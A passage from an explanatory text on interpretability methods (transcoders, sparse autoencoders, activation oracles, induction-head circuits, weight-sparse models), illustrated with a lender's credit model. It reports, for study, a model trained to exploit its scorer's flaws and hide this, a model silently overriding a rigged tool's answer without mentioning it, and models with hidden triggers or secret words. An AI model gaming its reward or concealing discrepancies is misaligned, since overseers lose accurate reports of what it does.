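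The graphs also don't show why the model attended to one word and not another, because step 3 takes the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked that option as correct, but not how the model recognised the correct option. A graph of a loan decision could easily have the same gap. It might show that "31,000" lowered the estimate without showing why the model gave that number so much weight and the applicant's income so little.

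Researchers would prefer a single diagram of the whole network to a new one for each prompt, but superposition also affects the connections between features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), another Anthropic study, examined a one-layer model's direct connections from the word fragment "IN" to possible next tokens. The strongest one led to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is a side effect of fitting many features into little space, and other parts of the network normally outweigh it. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect barely changed the model's predictions. Someone who tried to understand the network by following its strongest connections would therefore spend much of their time on ones that do nothing useful.

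### Four dimensions that were enough until the brackets changed

Researchers often check a simplified model on the same kind of text they used to simplify it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested simplified models on other kinds of text as well. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only correct closing bracket is "}".

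The transformers had two layers, each with one attention step. The first layer seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this to attend to the right opening bracket. The models were perfect on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, and nearly perfect on unfamiliar patterns. On sequences with deeper nesting than in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

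Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention step. In attention, a transformer computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and another, called a key, for each token it can draw on. It gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys best match the query. The researchers collected queries and keys from 1,000 training sequences, used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these varied most, and kept only those directions.

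With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost all correct. A researcher who tested only familiar patterns would have missed this difference and probably concluded that the four dimensions contained everything the attention step used. Replacing each query and key with the nearest of a few typical examples caused the same problem.

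The strongest directions seem to carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. This is enough for familiar sequences, but the original model also uses finer distinctions that account for little of the variation and matter mostly in harder cases. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did badly at some depths just beyond the training range, where the original succeeded.

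Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that doesn't depend on any sample of data. The original model spreads its attention over several brackets, while the simplified version gives all of it to the highest-scoring one. This version behaved like the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but it was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The original sometimes attended most to the right bracket but still gave the wrong answer because of the weight it put on others, which the simplification removed.

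A simplified model that outperforms the original is also unfaithful, because a faithful version would make the same mistakes. Someone who studied the four-dimensional version would expect the original to fail on new patterns that it handles well, while someone who studied the version with all-or-nothing attention would expect correct answers where the original gets them wrong. The second error is more dangerous for a lender's developer, whose job is to find the model's mistakes.

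The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. When they simplified one attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer), the model's predictions changed more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap did not appear on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the next bracket. Simplifying a head that apparently copies names from earlier in the function gave the worst results, reducing agreement with the original model on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

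All these models were tiny, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could worsen the problem. Using more varied data to choose the dimensions might help, but a weak but important feature could still be lost.

Anthropic trains its transcoders on a broad range of text for this reason, but unusual prompts still cause trouble. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers could at least see from these nodes that the explanation had failed, whereas there was no such warning sign with the four-dimensional bracket model.

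### The right answer by a different route

A simplified replacement can match the original model's outputs on every input and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder on a network that computes absolute values, and repeated one input many times in the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, although the original network processes it like any other. Using the special feature incurred a smaller sparsity penalty than using the three ordinary features the input would otherwise need.

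*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how a cross-layer transcoder can hide an entire step. The researchers built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is +1 or −1. The first layer looks for the differences:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

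The second layer checks whether both pairs differ:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The sum e + f + g + h reaches 2 only when the two values in each pair differ, and i is 1 only in that case.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every output perfectly but used no second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder had learned a lookup table, whereas the original model calculates the answer in two steps. A graph of the transcoder would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, with no link from e, f, g and h to i.

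The usual training penalty encourages this because it increases with each active feature, but increases only a little more when an active feature writes to further layers. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything the feature writes. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total of 2. If both arrangements reproduce the outputs equally well, training will tend to produce the single feature, which skips the intermediate step.

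Some evidence suggests that this happens in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs it was spread fairly evenly. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits of these models. The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma also came from different groups, so other differences in training may have contributed.

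In a comment on the team's blog post, one reader suggested that faithfulness is about how a replacement behaves on new inputs. The team replied that two methods can differ even if they always give the same result, as when one person multiplies by repeated addition and another uses the method taught at school. The reader answered that he cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs. His standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict a model's answers. But a regulator may ask whether the lender's model inferred an applicant's ethnicity from his address before it refused him, and this kind of transcoder tends to leave out such intermediate steps.

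The result doesn't cast much doubt on the Texas step in the Dallas example. A transcoder with this bias would be more likely to leave out such a step than to add a false one, and the experiments on Haiku itself also support the step. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is less certain, since it could partly be a shortcut that the transcoder learned and Haiku doesn't use.

### What interventions can test

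Researchers can expose the error in the XOR example by blocking the connection between the two layers. According to the transcoder's graph, this shouldn't matter, but the original network can no longer compute the answer. In all tests of this kind, researchers use the graph to predict what suppressing or switching on a feature will do, then make that change in the original model and compare the result.

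Ameisen and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They removed features from the 18-layer model one at a time and measured how much other features changed. The ranking of these effects correlated at 0.72 with the ranking the graphs predicted. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew with every further layer. The graphs therefore predict a feature's effects reasonably well in nearby layers but poorly many layers later.

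The tests in the case studies are less demanding. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. They also suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. A feature's activity in the transcoder is never negative, so this puts the model in a state it would not normally reach. The most convincing tests are ones like the California swap, where the model gives the specific new answer that the graph predicts.

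### Do the features help with a practical task?

Even an imperfect set of features could be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAE features with a linear probe (a weighted sum of the raw activations, fitted to labelled examples). They trained both on one set of requests and tested them on different ones, including new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). They had expected SAEs to do well on this test, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up on accidental patterns.

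The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on requests like those in training but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising.

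Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment doesn't test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a detector handle new jailbreaks. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few concepts, which is a question about classification in general. The DeepMind researchers answered that they had based their decision on many disappointing results, and that such a large gap suggests either that the SAEs had failed to find the concept of harmful intent or that the model has no such concept.

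Marks is probably right about the detectors built from a few features. But the team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction of the activations, not just a few features, and it too did worse on the new jailbreaks. The SAE must therefore have discarded some information the probe needed, which Marks's objection doesn't explain.

The two sides agree on a more modest use for SAEs, which is to sort activations into groups that can suggest what to investigate next. Using its SAEs, the DeepMind team found that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before comparing the methods. A bank could similarly use SAEs to find suspicious patterns in its model, then test them by changing real applications.

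### Putting activations into words

SAE features and attribution graphs take a lot of expert work to interpret. A newer approach trains a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) replaces some of the tokens in this language model's prompt with activations from the target model, then adds a question. Training uses questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after, or what instructions the target had received. The researchers then tested the oracles on new kinds of task, including extracting secret words from models trained to hide them.

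Researchers can score an oracle on questions with known answers, but a high score doesn't prove that it can read a model's reasoning. The oracle may recover the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only when the activations contain something the transcript doesn't, such as a secret the model learned in training. Tests with hidden words are therefore more informative than questions about the conversation.

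Oracles can also fail without any visible sign. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's plain-sentence answer doesn't indicate how certain it is. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, which are particular concepts that an oracle doesn't mention even though the activation contains them. If an oracle reports that the lender's model didn't use race, the lender can't take that as proof.

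A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions from which the second can recreate the activation accurately. The researchers measure success as

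1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

The score is 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it recreates every activation perfectly. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure does not require a description to be true, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions often contained false statements, such as a mention of a particular chronicle that the original text, about Korean historical records, never referred to. Such statements did not become rarer with training. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details,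 or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens.

The researchers also checked the descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

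In another case, testers asked the same model to solve an arithmetic problem using a code-running tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Agreement between two such different methods is better evidence than either provides alone. A bank would have a similar question to investigate if its agent ignored a verified income figure.

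The hardest test was an audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. With an NLA, the agent could do this without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. But the NLA had started as a copy of the audited model, so its own parameters already contained the information the agent was looking for. Some of the success may come from what the copy had already learned rather than from reading the activations.

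This makes the most valuable descriptions the hardest for the lender to trust. If an NLA describes the model as concerned about an applicant's debts, he can check whether the debts are in the file. But nothing in the file can confirm or refute a description of a prejudice that the model acquired in training.

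## Are small language models easier to understand, and do the findings hold for large ones?

Nobody knows everything a commercial language model has learned in training, but researchers can come closer with a small one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) compare research on small models to the study of model organisms in biology, which also leads to discoveries about other species.

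### What a small model makes possible

To find out what one part of a network does, researchers often run the model on a text, replace that part's output with its output on a different text, and see how the answer changes. A thorough study requires repeating this for every part and many texts, which soon takes a lot of computation. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, removed attention heads more than 50,000 times in a study of 34 models, but couldn't cover their larger models completely. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters but left out two larger ones because of the computation required.

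Tigges and colleagues used Pythia, an open family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers published 154 snapshots of each model from different points in training, so researchers can see when a mechanism forms. Some larger models have public training snapshots too. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also uses snapshots of OLMo 3, which comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

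Researchers can sometimes prove how a mechanism arises in the smallest models, but nobody has done so for a model that a lender would use. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training changes the model's parameters in only 19 independent ways, and found in experiments that just three of these account for the induction head. The time the induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input length.

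### The induction head

The mechanism in that study, the induction head, lets a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text. Suppose a loan file reads "Orla Venn owes 31,000. Orla", and each word is one token. The model should continue with "Venn", even if that name never appeared in its training data. Two attention heads in different layers make this possible:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each token some information about the token before it. The numbers for "Venn" now also record that "Orla" came just before.
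2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at the second "Orla" that matches any token with "Orla" before it. The key at "Venn" matches, so most of the attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the score for "Venn" as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues could confirm these steps from the parameters of small models without MLPs. In larger models, they identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. They found these heads in every ordinary model they studied that had more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters. But different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, they saw evidence that an earlier head copies the *position* of the first "Orla" to the second, and the induction head then attends one place further along.

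"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier text. The paper measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It describes its evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for large ones. It also warns that larger models have more heads, and so more room for other mechanisms.

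*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the proposal on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The paper compared induction heads with "function-vector heads", whose output represents the task the examples demonstrate. Each prompt gave ten worked examples of a task, then a new case. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt performance about as little as removing random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed in place.

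Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, since induction heads mattered more for predicting the 500th token in all but the smallest models. But the gap between the two kinds of head on worked examples widened with size, so someone who studied only the smallest model would have overestimated the role of induction heads in the others. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a difference by size. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token in an artificial sequence no better than chance, while a three-billion-parameter model still did somewhat better.

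### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang and colleagues studied a slightly harder task in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild" traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before, and where. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that "name-mover heads" pay to "John". The name-mover heads therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two other heads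 lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They measured how far the score for "Mary" exceeded the score for "John". In the full model, the average gap was 3.56.

- **Faithfulness.** With only the circuit active, the gap differed from the full model's by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
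- **Minimality.** Every head in the circuit contributed at least 1% of the original gap in some test.
- **Completeness.** Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should do equal damage to both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09.

The circuit failed on completeness, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't capture. The researchers had already found one of these. When they removed all the name-mover heads, the gap fell by only 5% because "backup" heads took over, so they added eight backup heads to the circuit. They didn't explain the MLPs, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

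The circuit did help the researchers predict a weakness. If the model picks the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead.

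Wang and colleagues summarised the circuit as a rule that finds the names, discards any that are repeated, and outputs the one that remains. When both names are repeated, this rule gives no answer, yet the model is usually right. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the circuit on its own did even better than the model on such sentences, with a gap of 2.72 compared with 2.12. This happened because the test disabled everything outside the circuit, which also removed the signal that "Mary" was repeated, so only "John" was left to suppress. When the researchers looked for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the original heads again, with a few extra connections. Wang and colleagues had therefore found the right heads, but their rule oversimplified what the heads do.

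The circuit also fails to explain most of the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 26,000 new prompts. The model got 225 wrong, and the circuit chose the same wrong name in only 14.2% of those cases. These failures barely affect overall agreement, because even a circuit that always chose the right name would match the model more than 99% of the time. Restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position raised the share of reproduced errors to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The circuit still did worse on errors than on correct answers about which the model was equally unsure, so the model's uncertainty doesn't explain the whole difference.

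After four years of work on one narrow task in a very small model, researchers can explain most of the model's successes and, with the added heads, about three quarters of its errors. A developer who wanted to know why a model wrongly refused some applicants would need an explanation of that model's errors.

### Why few parameters don't make a simple model

A small model has fewer parts to examine, but each part can be just as hard to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled individual weights from Pythia's 70-million-parameter model. They set each weight to zero, had a language model write a short rule for when this affected the predictions, and tested the rule on new text. Only 0.4% of the weights had a reliable rule, compared with 15% in a model trained to have mostly zero weights. Part of the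 difference may be that the sampled Pythia weights each had little effect, which left less to explain.

One likely cause of the difficulty is superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show when this happens. It receives a list x of five feature values, compresses them into two numbers, and tries to restore the original list:

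h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The features differ in importance, which means that errors on some cost the network more than errors on others. The researchers changed only how often the features were present:

| Each feature is present in | What the network learns to do |
|---|---|
| All inputs | Gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three |
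| 20% of inputs | Stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions and drops the least important |
| 10% of inputs | Stores all five, in directions that form a pentagon |

If each feature is present in 10% of inputs, any two coincide in only 1%, so sharing costs little. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the training error is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is a feature's importance and Wᵢ its direction. The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this version, storing more features than there are dimensions is never worth the overlap. With the ReLU it can be, because two features in opposite directions then disturb each other only when both are present.

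The experiment only partly supports the idea that a narrower network, with less room for the same language, must pack more features into each neuron. With 400 equally important features and far fewer dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. How tightly it packed them depended on how rare they were, and a narrower network mostly left more of them out. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later used a similar toy model and found that features tend to be either stored or not stored at all, and that frequent ones are represented better.

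If language models behave like the toy model studied by Elhage and colleagues, a small model is about as tangled as a large one but lacks the rarer features. It might represent salaries and debts but not royalties, so a study of it would miss whatever a larger model does with royalties. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy model applies to real networks.

### Following circuits from small models to larger ones

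The best evidence that findings transfer comes from Tigges and colleagues, who tracked models on four simple tasks, including the choice between Mary and John, over 300 billion tokens of training. Induction heads appeared after about two billion tokens in most of the models, and name-mover heads after two to eight billion. The roles of individual heads changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head formed at four billion tokens and stopped functioning as one at 30 billion, while other heads took over. But the overall procedure stayed the same. The measures the researchers had built around this model's circuit also gave high scores in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

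But the larger models' circuits generally had more parts, and they used heads for detecting repeated names that the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked. The researchers also point out that they studied only tasks that small models can do, in a single family of models trained on the same data. A harder task may have several possible solutions, and a large model may not use the same one as a small model.

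Results are more mixed when models from different families are compared. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) were 52–82% structurally similar across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that the design of the attention step affected circuits in Pythia and Qwen2.5 more than the number of parameters did. Even within Qwen2.5, the circuit for recalling facts changed abruptly above a certain size and came to depend on a single bottleneck. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in differently designed models of about one billion parameters. It notes that if this is still true above 70 billion parameters, each of the largest models will need its own analysis.

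However, similarity in structure is a poor measure of whether a mechanism transfers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models of two to four billion parameters. With one popular method, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing another task's circuit. Circuits that two methods found for the same task shared just 23% of their combined parts, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%. A high overlap between a small and a large model's circuits could therefore just reflect the method, or parts that every task needs.

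Low overlap is equally hard to interpret. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also worked for other kinds. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To find out whether two models share a mechanism, researchers therefore have to change the mechanism in each and compare the effects.

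Single features may also be organised differently in larger models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with two hidden triggers, one linked to French and one to German. It used sparse autoencoders to look for features that reliably detected both triggers. A one-billion-parameter model had none in the ten layers that allowed a comparison, while an eight-billion-parameter model had some in 13 of 27. A researcher who assumed that the larger model also used separate features for each trigger might disable one trigger and wrongly think the other was unaffected. But sparse autoencoders can miss features, which may explain some of the difference between the models.

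### An attempt at 70 billion parameters

Some abilities can't be studied in a small model because it doesn't have them. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) investigated how Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice exam. It chose the right letter 68% of the time. The seven-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing among four options, and it also failed on an artificial version of the task that required no knowledge.

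Methods developed on small models also worked on Chinchilla, a large model. The researchers found that 32 of its more than 5,000 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLPs had a large direct effect on its answers to multiple-choice questions. When they copied the outputs of these 45 parts from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. Some heads attend to the correct letter and copy it.

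The researchers were less successful at explaining how these heads recognise the correct letter. They reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss on questions labelled A to D, and these dimensions seemed to represent an option's place in the list. But when they replaced the labels with random letters, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. The explanation was therefore incomplete on new inputs, as it was for the bracket models of Friedman and colleagues.

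A model's size alone doesn't determine which abilities it has. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller Chinchilla failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested models, including a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions. All of them correctly answered at least about 59% of the questions used to find the circuits. Researchers can now study this ability in a much smaller model, but they can't assume it works the same way in Chinchilla.

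### What would justify a claim about a large model

Of what researchers develop on small models, the methods transfer best to large ones, although they cost more to use there. Known mechanisms such as induction heads also give researchers something specific to look for in a large model. Researchers need other models to study anything a small model never learned, including the effects of later training. Pythia's models have only learned to predict text, whereas developers usually train commercial models further to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse some requests. If a bank trains its model to stop mentioning applicants' neighbourhoods, a Pythia circuit can't show what that training changed. OLMo 3 comes in versions with and without such further training, so researchers can test whether a mechanism survives it.

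The evidence needed depends on the claim. To show that a large model *contains* a mechanism, researchers should use the small model to predict what they will find in the large one and what will happen when they change it, then make that change. To show that the mechanism also *accounts for* a behaviour, they should check that removing it disrupts the behaviour more than removing random parts does. They should also rule out that related parts produce the behaviour instead, a possibility Yin and Steinhardt tested for induction heads. The proposed mechanism should reproduce the model's errors and still explain its behaviour on new kinds of input.

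Outside researchers can only predict whether a mechanism found in other models also operates in a large model whose internals they can't inspect. The prediction is more credible if the mechanism has played the same role across several sizes and in more than one model family, including models with the later training that commercial ones receive. Induction heads recur across sizes and families, but they are not consistently the main explanation of learning from examples.

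A lender using such a model can still test part of the forecast by changing details like postcodes in real applications and comparing the model's answers.

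## Can a language model be built to be readable from the start?

Researchers who want to find out how a model reaches its decisions usually have to look inside a network that wasn't designed to be understood. Some developers try to avoid this problem by training models to be easier to understand. OpenAI has trained small models with so few connections that researchers can trace some of them by hand. The company Guide Labs has trained a model with eight billion parameters that expresses each prediction as a sum of concepts, some of which have names.

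### Training a network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Superposition spreads a concept over many neurons, which takes many connections. With only a few available, a concept such as "opening quotation mark" is more likely to end up with one or two neurons of its own.

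The method adds one operation to ordinary training:

1. The program makes the usual small adjustment to every weight.
2. In each table of weights, it keeps the largest ones, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It repeats both steps, and keeps fewer weights as training goes on.

In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. After the program sets a weight to zero, the next adjustment can make it non-zero again. The researchers also limited the activations so that only about a quarter are non-zero.

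The models learned from Python code. To see how readable they were, Gao and his co-authors wrote 20 small tasks in which a model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one task, it has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

A second program then searches for the smallest part of the network that can do each task. It gives a switch to every node, meaning every neuron and every channel that carries numbers into or out of a layer. Switching off a node freezes it at its average activity on the training text. The program adjusts the switches to reduce both the errors and the number of nodes in use, until the average loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The nodes still on, and the non-zero weights between them, form the circuit.

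Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, the model became much worse at that task.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing quoted text has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. In code that begins print("hello, it works like this:

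1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The query at the end of the text is always the same, so the head attends to the opening mark, wherever it is.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. If the signal is positive, a double mark gets the higher score, and if it is negative, a single mark does.

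This account fully explains how a few numbers produce an answer, including the attention patterns, which attribution graphs leave unexplained. But the main components have 32 other connections to the rest of the network, and some of the nodes respond to other things in ordinary code. The circuit explains what they do in this task, but they may have other functions too.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head produces two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

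An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on length. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the model closes a list with two brackets when the average is above 0.15. After ten tokens, a list inside another list has two opening brackets and an average of 0.2, while a simple list has one and an average of 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But once the nested list is 40 tokens long, its average is only 0.05, and the model wrongly closes it with a single bracket.

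Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the complete sparse model. They also correctly predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list would make the model add one bracket too many. Dense models of similar ability made the error on long lists too. Gao and colleagues don't report whether brackets in a comment also caused errors in the dense models.

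The long-list result is the paper's best evidence that a readable model can reveal something about ordinary ones. It doesn't prove that dense models count by averaging, since other ways of counting might also fail on long lists. But researchers would have had little reason to look for this error without the small circuit.

The circuits are messier than their short descriptions suggest. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. For the bracket counter, they removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. Their description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. They were less certain about the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. It seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code defines it and later use the name to look up the type, much as an induction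 head finds an earlier word.

### Can pruning find a circuit that isn't there?

A replication in February 2026 confirmed part of this work but gave reasons to doubt that the circuits show what the model does. It used models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, but on the third only some of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but tests of whether they were faithful gave four troubling results.

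- **A nonsense task.** The ordinary task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The nonsense version required "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Nothing in the training text would teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task took about 10 nodes.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only channels that were active on names and almost silent elsewhere.
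- **Changed roles.** One node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.
- **Different answers on new sentences.** In sentences about two people, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The pruning program saw only pairs of a man and a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second person and choosing the opposite pronoun. The program often found circuits that failed almost completely when both people were of the same sex. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it can't have been using that shortcut.

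A search that can switch off any of thousands of nodes can evidently build a working circuit from parts that normally do something else. Transformers make this easier because they adjust the overall scale of the activations before the final step, so when most nodes are off, the few that remain have an exaggerated effect. In the replication, fixing this scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. It also made them behave more like the full model on new sentences in one case and less like it in another.

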